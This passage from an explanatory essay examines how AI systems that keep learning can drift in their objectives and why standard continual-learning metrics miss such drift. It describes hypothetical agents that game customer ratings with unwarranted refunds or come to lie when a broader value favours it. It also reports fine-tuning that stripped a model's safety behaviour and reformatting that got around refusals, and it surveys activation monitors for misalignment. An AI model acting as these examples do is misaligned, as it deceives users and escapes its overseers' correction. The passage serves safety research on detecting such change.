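$$r=\max\!\Big(10^{-6},\ 0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\Big)$$

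for any $n$ below ten. This gives:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent gets the same point for chopping the last tree as for chopping any other. The penalty comes later, when it has almost nothing to chop for a long time. By the time the agent had evidence against chopping every tree, most of its environments were bare.

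The agent recovered because trees could still reappear and because it was learning in 256 copies of the environment at once. Even if all the copies were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of a tree appearing to zero. The agent again cut down every tree. It kept learning, but it never recovered because there were no trees left to learn from.

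Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes when correction comes in time. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must also be unable to quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources. Tree Gridworld with a minimum chance of zero is not low-stakes, because a few decisions destroy all future reward.

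Many mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms have the same limitation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most of them assume every mistake is recoverable. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is of a kind the agent could learn if mistakes were recoverable, the agent can ask for help less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor.

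*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) similarly has the agent act normally in states close to ones it has already asked about and ask for help elsewhere. In Tree Gridworld, asking for help once, when three trees were left, could have saved the forest. However, the approach may fail on a conflict test because it depends on recognising unfamiliar states, and such a test can consist entirely of familiar parts.

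Even fast feedback helps only if it distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. If customers give high ratings to an agent that hands out unnecessary refunds, more learning from ratings will strengthen the habit. The essay on continual learning argues that developers can choose training environments with alignment in mind, but an agent that learns during deployment learns from whatever its job rewards.

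### Value systematisation

An agent might also revise its aims by reasoning about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that an agent could start to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The proposal is an argument about future systems rather than an experimental finding, and Ngo agrees that it is very speculative.

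The process trades simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values one already has. An AI system that valued both forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might reinterpret both as gaining influence over people. A more benign system might turn concern for human morality and cooperation with other AI systems into benevolence towards everyone.

An agent that once valued honesty for its own sake could come to value it only as a means to some broader value. Tests of old tasks might not detect this change, because the agent would keep telling the truth in familiar situations and start lying when a lie served that value better. Ngo doubts that distance between weights is a good measure of conservatism, because a change could preserve most of an agent's goals while altering which are ends and which are means. A penalty on weight changes might therefore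 do little to prevent this kind of change.

The opposite is possible too. Suppose an agent values acquiring resources, and its developers fine-tune it in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, so the broader value might disappear.

The essay on continual learning applies Ngo's idea to agents with memory. According to the essay, such agents will probably reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, when human preferences are unclear, or when their understanding of the world changes. Developers may also encourage reflection deliberately. A model without memory loses its conclusions when the session ends, but an agent with memory can store them and act on them later. If many copies share the memory, one copy's revision could spread to the rest.

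Researchers disagree about whether any of this is likely. An agent can work out how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth having, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. One commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent that values three things would replace them with a fourth just because the fourth summarises them neatly. The agent could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original values. Ngo replies that values often conflict or give no clear answer, so a capable agent would have a reason to systematise them. But an agent could settle each conflict as it arises, without adopting a general principle. People seldom try to systematise their taste in food, and Ngo thinks AI systems may systematise their values much less than humans do.

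The essay's main suggestion is to keep reasoning and memory in readable text, so that monitors can spot a worrying change of goals before the agent acts on it. Spotting such a change would be much harder if the agent stored its conclusions in its weights.

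## Why standard continual-learning metrics miss a change of objective

A developer who can't detect a change of objective from a system's weights has to rely on its test scores. Continual-learning researchers usually arrange these scores in a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with gradient episodic memory.

### The accuracy matrix

Suppose a model learns $T$ tasks in order, and each task has its own test set. After every stage of training, the developer tests the model on all $T$ tasks, including those it hasn't learnt yet. The results form a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training through task $i$. With three tasks and invented numbers, it might look like this:

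| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| After task 2 | 86% | 90% | 35% |
| After task 3 | 74% | 84% | 88% |

The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model learnt it. Entries below the diagonal are scores on old tasks, and entries above it are scores on tasks the model has not yet learnt.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato derive three metrics from the matrix. If $b_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$ of a network with random weights, average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer are

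$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j},\qquad \mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}),\qquad \mathrm{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}(R_{j-1,j}-b_j)$$

Backward transfer compares the model's final score on each old task with its score just after it learnt that task, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer uses the model's score on each task just before it trains on that task.

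Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure that starts from the best earlier score instead:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\Big)$$

They object that backward transfer ignores any improvement that the model makes and then loses. In the example, accuracy on task 1 rises from 80% to 86% before falling to 74%. Backward transfer counts this as a loss of 6 points, and the forgetting measure counts it as a loss of 12. If random weights give 20% on every task, the four results are:

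| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (74 + 84 + 88) / 3 | 82% |
| Backward transfer | (−6 − 6) / 2 | −6 points |
| Forward transfer | (10 + 15) / 2 | 12.5 points |
| Forgetting | (12 + 6) / 2 | 9 points |

Adel describes another metric that uses the same entries, the "performance dropping rate", which subtracts the average accuracy after the last task from the accuracy after the first. In this example, the rate is 80 − 82 = −2 points, which looks like a small gain even though the model has forgotten part of both old tasks.

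Forward transfer has competing definitions too. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which introduces a set of photographs for continual learning, averages every entry above the diagonal, giving 30%. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) mainly reports a version that averages the scores on new tasks after the model has learnt them, which gives 89% but doesn't test the model on unseen tasks.

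### Why no formula can recover what the tests left out

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that $R$ contains the "sufficient statistics" for their three metrics, meaning that nothing else about the model affects them. This sets a simple limit. Let $G(R)$ be any metric computed from the matrix. For two training runs A and B,

$$R^A=R^B\ \Rightarrow\ G(R^A)=G(R^B)$$

whatever the two models do on inputs outside the test sets. A cleverer formula for $G$ wouldn't help, because the matrix contains no information about those inputs. Some metrics also use a baseline, such as the accuracy of a model trained on all the data at once, but this adds nothing if both runs use the same baseline.

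The two models can disagree even on the test inputs. If each gets 90% of 1,000 images right but they make their mistakes on entirely different images, they disagree on 200 images.

Equal scores can't rule out different goals, but this argument doesn't show how often the goals differ. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a method on past and present tasks "in the hope that this will reflect" its behaviour on future ones.

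In the coin-and-exit calculation, the standard metrics do not detect the change of objective at all. If we score only whether a learner goes to the correct side, the learners trained with replay, with the diagonal penalty and with no protection all score 100% on old and new levels, so they tie on every metric. However, only the learner trained with the diagonal penalty still goes to the coin when the two goals conflict.

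Measuring the size of the errors leads to a worse choice of learner, because the learner trained with replay has the lowest error on old levels but has stopped pursuing the coin entirely.

Language models can also change a great deal while their retention scores look good. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained one adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they also measured the KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of reference questions held out of training.

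For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, backward transfer after all three tasks was +3 points, meaning that its accuracy on the earlier tasks had improved on average. Yet its divergence on the reference questions had risen from 0.37 to 3.27 during the arithmetic stage. This rise need not mean that the model had a new objective, because some of it may reflect a change of format. Paula and colleagues trained the model to reply with only an option letter or a number, and they measured divergence on the first token of each reply. Divergence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Across the three models they tested, the correlation between the two was −0.85 with the tasks in the original order but only −0.29 with the order reversed.

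### When a score falls but the knowledge survives

A score can also fall when the objective hasn't changed, as with the agent that forgot how far it could jump but still walked to a coin on open ground. Sometimes the score falls only because the test has become harder.

Adel gives the example of a network that first learns to tell the digit 1 from 2, and later 7 from 8. If the test includes a task label, the network only has to choose between 1 and 2 for an image from the first task. Without the label, it has to choose among all four digits. If it gives an image of a 1 a score of 0.4 for "1", 0.5 for "7" and almost nothing for the others, it answers correctly with the label but answers "7" without it. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticises the forgetting measure for counting this kind of confusion between similar classes as forgetting.

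Language models can lose access to knowledge they still have. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

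Zheng and colleagues checked whether the facts were gone by briefly retraining the model on questions about half of the original people and testing it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training, even though the retraining couldn't have taught the model facts about those people. They conclude that the model had mostly lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply its knowledge to a task, rather than agreement with human values.

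The retention score therefore greatly understated what the model knew, and it could also make comparisons between methods misleading. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised its final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%, while elastic weight consolidation raised it only to 13%. These differences may largely reflect how well each method keeps the facts accessible.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety behaviour. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

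The safety result is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten refusals might themselves teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general, whereas they couldn't teach it a stranger's birthday. The quick recovery suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the original safety training was still there. Even if the old behaviour is easy to restore, the model complies with harmful requests until somebody retrains it, so its behavioural objective has changed in the meantime.

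### Forgetting that reverses itself

How much a model seems to have forgotten can depend on when someone tests it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two groups of invented people whose cities, employers and other details came from separate lists. Without showing it the first group again, they then trained it on new people whose details came only from the second group's lists. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learnt the new facts, and then slowly declined.

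A matrix with one row per task records only one point on this curve. The same training run could show severe forgetting if the task ended during the collapse, and much less if it ended a little later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow for more rows, so a developer could test more often and see the whole curve.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for an old fact $a$ into two parts:

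$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ contains the scores the model gives to every possible answer at step $t$. The shift $c(t)$ is the average change for all old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for an individual fact.

Suppose the model is asked for someone's home town and gives Boston, the correct answer, a score of 5. The next-best city on the first group's list scores 3, and the best on the second group's list scores 1. If the common shift adds 6 to every city on the second list, one of them gets the top score, 7. But Boston still scores higher than every other city on its own list, so subtracting the shift restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in their model, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

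Something similar happened in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly chosen details, but recall never recovered during training when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. Even then, removing the largest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, so the lasting fall in accuracy didn't mean the facts had been erased. These experiments concern factual recall in small models, and a disposition such as honesty may behave differently.

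### Safety scores and lost capability

A change in how a model formats its answers can look like a change in its values. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. One task was to answer science questions with a single letter. After training on it, some models also replied to the unsafe requests with a single character.

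Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled many of these replies unsafe. The table compares the single-letter task with mathematics problems that required written solutions.

| Model and training task | Task accuracy, before and after | Replies judged harmful, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, single-letter science | 78% to 87% | 27% to 49% |
| Qwen-3-8B, single-letter science | 86% to 91% | 7% to 36% |
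| Qwen-3-4B, written mathematics | 58% to 73% | 27% to 8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, written mathematics | 44% to 77% | 7% to 7% |

A model that replies "C" to a request for dangerous instructions has neither refused nor helped, so we can infer almost nothing from that reply about what the model would do if it could still write a proper answer. The safety scores alone are therefore poor evidence that training on science questions made the models malicious.

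Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure capability alongside safety. They recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model and so helps flag incoherent replies. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format the model was trained on. That could create a different problem. In work they cite, turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions got around models' refusals.

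The choice of test matters even when replies are coherent. After training on the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Both results could be accurate, since the sets contain different requests, but a developer who had used only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### Where the matrix can reveal a change

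Forward transfer is a partial exception, because it depends on performance on tasks that the model hasn't trained on yet. Suppose the second task in a sequence consists of levels with the coin on the left and the exit on the right, and only the coin earns points. Before training on it, an agent that seeks coins would score close to 100% and an agent that seeks the exit would score close to 0%, so the entry $R_{1,2}$ would distinguish them.

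However, the standard formula uses only one score for each new task, taken just before the model trains on it. To detect drift, a developer needs to repeat the same unseen test at several stages. *The CLEAR Benchmark* averages every entry above the diagonal, which includes some repeated tests. In the three-task example, it uses the scores on task 3 after both task 1 and task 2. But averaging these scores hides the change between them, and once the model trains on task 3, that test no longer measures how it handles an unfamiliar task. No version of forward transfer can detect a change of goal during the last task, because no unseen task remains.

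Paula and colleagues' reference questions avoid this problem because they are never used in training. A fixed set like this can reveal a change of objective if it contains conflict tests.

An ordinary test set may also contain a few conflicts by chance. If they make up 10 of 1,000 items, a complete switch of goals lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from the choice of test items is about 0.95 points, so a developer who drew a fresh test set each time would probably miss the change. Reusing the same items reduces that noise. Giving the ten conflicts their own column in the matrix would help much more, since a complete switch would lower that column's score from 100% to 0%. But the developer would first have to know which items were conflicts, and therefore which goals to distinguish.

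### Average lifelong error

Some researchers question whether retention is the right thing to measure in the first place. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that trying to do well on every past task assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. They instead use average lifelong error, an objective from earlier work by Kumar and colleagues. For a learner that runs for $N$ steps, it is

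$$\mathrm{ALE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_n,o_{n+1})\big]$$

where $\pi_n$ is the learner's policy at step $n$, $o_{n+1}$ is the next observation and $\ell$ is the error on it. Old tasks matter only if they come back or help the learner with new ones.

Lanzillotta and colleagues compared a learner that trains on all past and current data with one that starts from scratch on each task. On CLEAR, whose photographs change gradually between 2004 and 2014, the learner that used past data averaged 68% accuracy over its lifetime, and the one that started from scratch averaged 47%. On a sequence of five unrelated image collections, the learner that started from scratch did better, averaging 47% against 43%.

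They also derive how long a task must last for starting afresh to give lower total error. Suppose a fresh start adds 300 units of error in total while the learner catches up, and that once both learners have settled, the one trained on all the data has 0.1 more error per step because it must compromise between tasks. Starting afresh then gives lower total error for any task longer than 300 / 0.1 = 3,000 steps.

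Average lifelong error is probably a better measure than retention for a system whose only job is to perform well as conditions change, but it doesn't identify the learner's goal. Two learners that make the same errors on every observation that arrives get the same score, whatever they would have done in other situations. If the old levels in the coin-and-exit example never return and every later level has no coin, a learner that still gives the coin a weight of 0.9 and the exit a weight of 1 makes no errors, and neither does one that gives the coin no weight and the exit a weight of 1.

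Unlike rerunning old tests, average lifelong error includes conflicts that arise in use, because the learner is scored on each observation before it can learn from it. But if errors range from 0 to 1, ten conflicts in 10,000 steps can add at most 0.001 to the average. The result also depends on how $\ell$ scores those conflicts. If customer ratings determine the error, an agent that drifts towards giving unnecessary refunds could have a lower lifelong error than one that keeps to its original instructions.

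Lanzillotta and colleagues accept retention as the standard where memory matters more than immediate performance, and they don't present average lifelong error as the right objective for every purpose. Memory matters more, for example, when a system has a rule for handling a rare emergency. Forgetting the rule adds nothing to the system's lifelong error until the emergency happens.

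## Tests that can reveal a change of objective

To build a conflict test, a developer lists the goals that could explain the learner's past behaviour and looks for situations where those goals require different actions. The developer then checks that the learner can carry out each action, and compares its choices before and after the new training.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI agent handles refund requests. It has always followed the refund policy and received good ratings, so either could be its goal. The two goals conflict when a customer who is about to rate the agent asks for a refund they aren't entitled to. An agent that aims to follow the policy would refuse, while one that aims for good ratings would pay.

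If the agent pays more often in these cases after new training, it may be seeking ratings, it may have forgotten the policy, or it may have become more generous to everyone. The developer adds control cases to distinguish these explanations. The counts below are invented for illustration, with 200 cases in each row.

| Situation | Response counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer is entitled to a refund | Pays | 196 | 195 |
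| Not entitled, and a supervisor says to refuse | Refuses | 198 | 197 |
| Not entitled, and no rating will follow | Refuses | 188 | 182 |
| Not entitled, and the customer will leave a rating | Refuses | 184 | 150 |

The agent can still both pay and refuse, and it mostly applies the policy when no rating is at stake. But in the conflict cases, refusals fell from 92% to 75%.

To estimate the sampling error, the developer counts the cases in which the agent's choice changed. Suppose $b=40$ cases went from refusing to paying and $c=6$ went the other way, out of $n=200$. The standard error of the drop is

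$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{46-\frac{34^2}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 23 points. With the same proportions but only 20 cases, it would run from about −3 to 37 points, and the developer couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

Some of the drop might have nothing to do with ratings. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies how hints in a question affect a model's answers, handles this problem by running every question with and without the hint and subtracting the rate at which the model picks the hinted answer without it. The subtraction matters because models tend to favour options that come early in a list, whatever the hint. In the refund example, the prospect of a rating lowered refusals by 2 points before training (from 94% to 92%) and by 16 points afterwards (from 91% to 75%). Ratings therefore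 account for about 14 points of the 17-point drop. If we treat the four samples as independent, the 95% interval for that figure is roughly 5 to 23 points.

This would be good evidence that a coming rating affects the agent more than it used to. It wouldn't show that the agent cares only about ratings, since the agent still refuses three-quarters of the time. The agent might also be trying to avoid upsetting people, if customers who mention ratings tend to sound angrier. The developer could check this by adding cases in which a calm auditor gives high ratings for correct refusals. An agent that seeks ratings should refuse in those cases.

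### Choosing tests by elimination

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this way of choosing tests into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the existing observations. It finds a change to the situation for which at least two candidates predict different results, tries that change on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted change within a set cost would separate the remaining candidates.

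If the true system was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate agrees with it on every permitted change within that limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that passive observation can't guarantee this, however much data there is, if the data never include the situations that would distinguish the candidates.

The researchers tested the algorithm on networks trained to recognise images of three handwritten digits. In the training images, the colour of the ink varied with the size of the number, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate as a rule based only on colour. The algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what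 a network was responding to.

Language model developers usually can't write down every candidate objective this precisely, but they can still choose tests the same way. If a learner's choices are as orderly as those of Brown and Young's maze agents, the results of some tests can also help predict the results of others.

### Networks that use different cues

Without referring to goals, a developer can ask which features of an input a model relies on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* using counterfactual datasets, which are copies of a test set with only one feature changed. They call a model invariant to a change if the change doesn't increase its loss, and call two models mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes.

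In one experiment, researchers added a small box to photographs from ten classes, in a position that depended on the class. A network could then classify an image by its contents or by the position of the box. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the researchers' own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning.

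| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the usual place, different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The last row gives the share of images that a network labelled according to the box instead of the picture. On images without boxes, the two networks perform almost equally well, with the one that relies on boxes slightly ahead. The two differ by 50 points when the boxes are moved. The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so ordinary fine-tuning put little pressure on the network to stop using them.

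### The path between two sets of weights

Lubana and colleagues also looked for a sign of such differences in the weights. Suppose $\theta_A$ contains a model's weights before new training and $\theta_B$ its weights afterwards. A developer can blend the two in different proportions and measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each blend. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard formula for the loss barrier between two models with similar losses:

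$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

The models are linearly connected if every blend does about as well as the two originals, and there is a barrier between them if some blend does much worse.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models with a barrier between them must rely on different features. The conjecture allows for symmetries, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, which changes the weights but not what the network computes. They prove it for a small network in a simplified setting and support it with experiments on larger ones. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate produced a barrier and the network stopped relying on the boxes, while with lower rates there was usually no barrier and the network kept using them. Their own fine-tuning method creates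 a barrier between the old and new weights and also trains the network to represent images with and without the box similarly. It therefore only works on a feature the developer has already identified.

The coin-and-exit learner shows that the converse of the conjecture is false. Replay moved its weights on the coin and the exit from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1). Every blend of the old and new weights sums to 1, so it scores perfectly on old levels and there is no barrier. But when the coin is on the left and the exit is on the right, the learner switches from the coin to the exit a little under halfway along the path, just as it did when a router gave the adapter more weight. Measuring the loss along the path on these conflict levels would reveal the change, but so would simply testing the final learner on them.

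Work on language has produced mixed evidence on whether barriers between models reflect different ways of generalising. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers on the same tasks and found that the models formed clusters, linearly connected within each cluster but separated by barriers from the others. On unusual examples from a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster behaved as though word order didn't matter, while models in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. The barriers in this study did correspond to different ways of generalising.

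In larger language models, a path without a barrier is weak evidence about how the models behave. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models with versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Four models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families showed no barrier on Wikipedia text, even though instruction training is meant to change how a model responds to people. The loss did rise, by roughly 7 nats, between a base Qwen model and versions with extensive further training on code or mathematics. With a rise that large, a blend typically gives the correct next word fragment about a thousandth of the probability that the trained model gives it. New skills alone could have caused this barrier, without any change of objective.

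The measured barrier also depends on how researchers handle the networks' symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the barrier between the same two small language models was 4.35 without aligning their neurons, 1.57 with a common alignment method and 0.41 with a better one. Alignment matters less for checkpoints from one training run, whose neurons usually still correspond. But low-loss paths are also common in continual learning. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) found them between networks trained on tasks in sequence and networks trained on the tasks together. Conflict tests are therefore worth running even when there is no barrier, though finding one is a reason to run more.

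### Monitoring directions inside a model

Conflict tests depend on somebody thinking of the right situation. Researchers have also looked for changes in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

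Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the same approach to build a vector for altruism. They gave Qwen 2.5-7B 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to answer either altruistically or selfishly, and recorded the average activations at one layer during each answer. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the activations for the $i$th altruistic and selfish answers, and $S$ is the set of pairs in which the answers clearly differed, the vector is

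$$v=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(P_i-N_i)$$

The score of a new answer with activations $a$ is the inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$. For example, if altruistic answers averaged (3, 1) and selfish ones (1, 1), $v$ would be their difference, (2, 0), and an answer with activations (2.5, 4) would score 5. To monitor training, a developer can give the model the same prompts before and after an update and measure how much the score changes.

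These directions affect what a model does. When Sun and Zhang added three times the altruism vector to the model's activations, the average amount it gave away in a game rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. As they added more of a forgiveness vector, another model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. After a partner had betrayed its trust, for example, the model spoke of rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. A vector built from how answers sound may therefore be a better measure of what a model says than of what it does.

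According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, Chen and colleagues found that changes in a model's character traits during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the vectors for those traits. A single vector is a useful but imperfect alarm. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reconstructed Chen's vector for "evil" and trained detectors on it. Two versions each raised false alarms in 8.4% of harmless cases, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of harmful ones. A monitor that tracked seven traits at once balanced false alarms and misses better.

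A fixed vector can remain meaningful through a lot of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining still steered the finished model. But the kind of training seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which training an adapter on insecure code moved a model along the persona direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In another of their experiments, steering a model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. Each condition in that experiment used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a monitor validated on adapters may not work for full fine-tuning.

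### Internal changes during ordinary task training

Elcock and colleagues, whose behavioural tests found more drift after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, also examined their models' activations. For each of seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction from human operators), they collected contrasting examples and found the average activations of each group, $\mu_{pos}$ and $\mu_{neg}$. They then measured how training changed the distance between the groups:

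$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{pos}-\mu_{neg}\rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert\mu_{pos}-\mu_{neg}\rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio for several concepts, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. Across models and checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
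|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

These correlations are strong for such a simple measure, but the intervals may be too narrow because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. The signs differ between concepts, so a developer needs behavioural data to tell whether a falling ratio is good or bad. For corrigibility, the measure accounts for only about 42% of the variation in behaviour.

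During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours got worse and then partly recovered, but the activations showed that the models' representations kept moving further from where they had started. Elcock and colleagues conclude that the recovery wasn't simply a return to the original state. A model whose scores have recovered might therefore respond differently to the next round of training, as Lu and colleagues' matched models did.

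These results don't identify a model's goal. The ratio measures how sharply a model distinguishes power-seeking answers from neutral ones, which it could do perfectly while preferring either. For power-seeking and corrigibility, the behavioural data also came from choices between two written answers, so the correlations show that activations track a model's stated preferences. A stronger test would check whether activations predict actions in conflict tests.

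An internal change can also be harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes cases in which the components that carry out a computation change during training but the computation stays the same. The survey adds that in nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings, researchers identified the signal after they knew how training had turned out. A developer relying on such a signal should set the alarm threshold before training starts.

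### Testing a system that keeps changing

A system that learns after release can pass every test and behave differently a few days later. Retesting it after each update would help, but this is impractical if millions of copies learn separately from their own users. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes over time, as well as the version its developers release.

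Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a controlled environment where each would learn over many sessions. Some copies would follow scripts, including hostile ones, others would deal with simulated users, and others would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would turn off learning, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and then turn learning back on. For the refund agent, they could run the conflict test every 50 sessions to see which kinds of customer make it refuse less often.

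The sandbox would also supply training data for a predictive monitor. The monitor would forecast a system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs, and attach a confidence level to each forecast. If it predicted that a deployed refund agent was likely to start paying for ratings, the company could intervene before that happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a simple precedent by Bigelow and others, who predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context.

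The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. The paper names two obstacles that could defeat the proposal. One is that small differences between copies might grow rapidly, as they do in the weather. A difference of 0.001 that doubled with every session would exceed 1 after ten sessions, and long-range forecasts would fail even if evaluators knew exactly how the system learns.

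A system might also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Suppose a refund agent remembers what earned good ratings. Most copies might settle into following the policy, while a copy whose first few customers were unusually angry settles into refunding everyone. If no copy in the sandbox had such a start, the evaluators wouldn't see the second pattern. Tests can therefore prove that a bad attractor exists by finding one copy that settles into it, but they can't rule one out, however many copies behave well.

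Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers could design systems to avoid these problems. Update rules could make nearby states converge, and the system could stop learning or return to an earlier state when forecasts become unreliable. It is not yet known whether this is possible for a general-purpose system without making it much less useful.

### What these tests can miss

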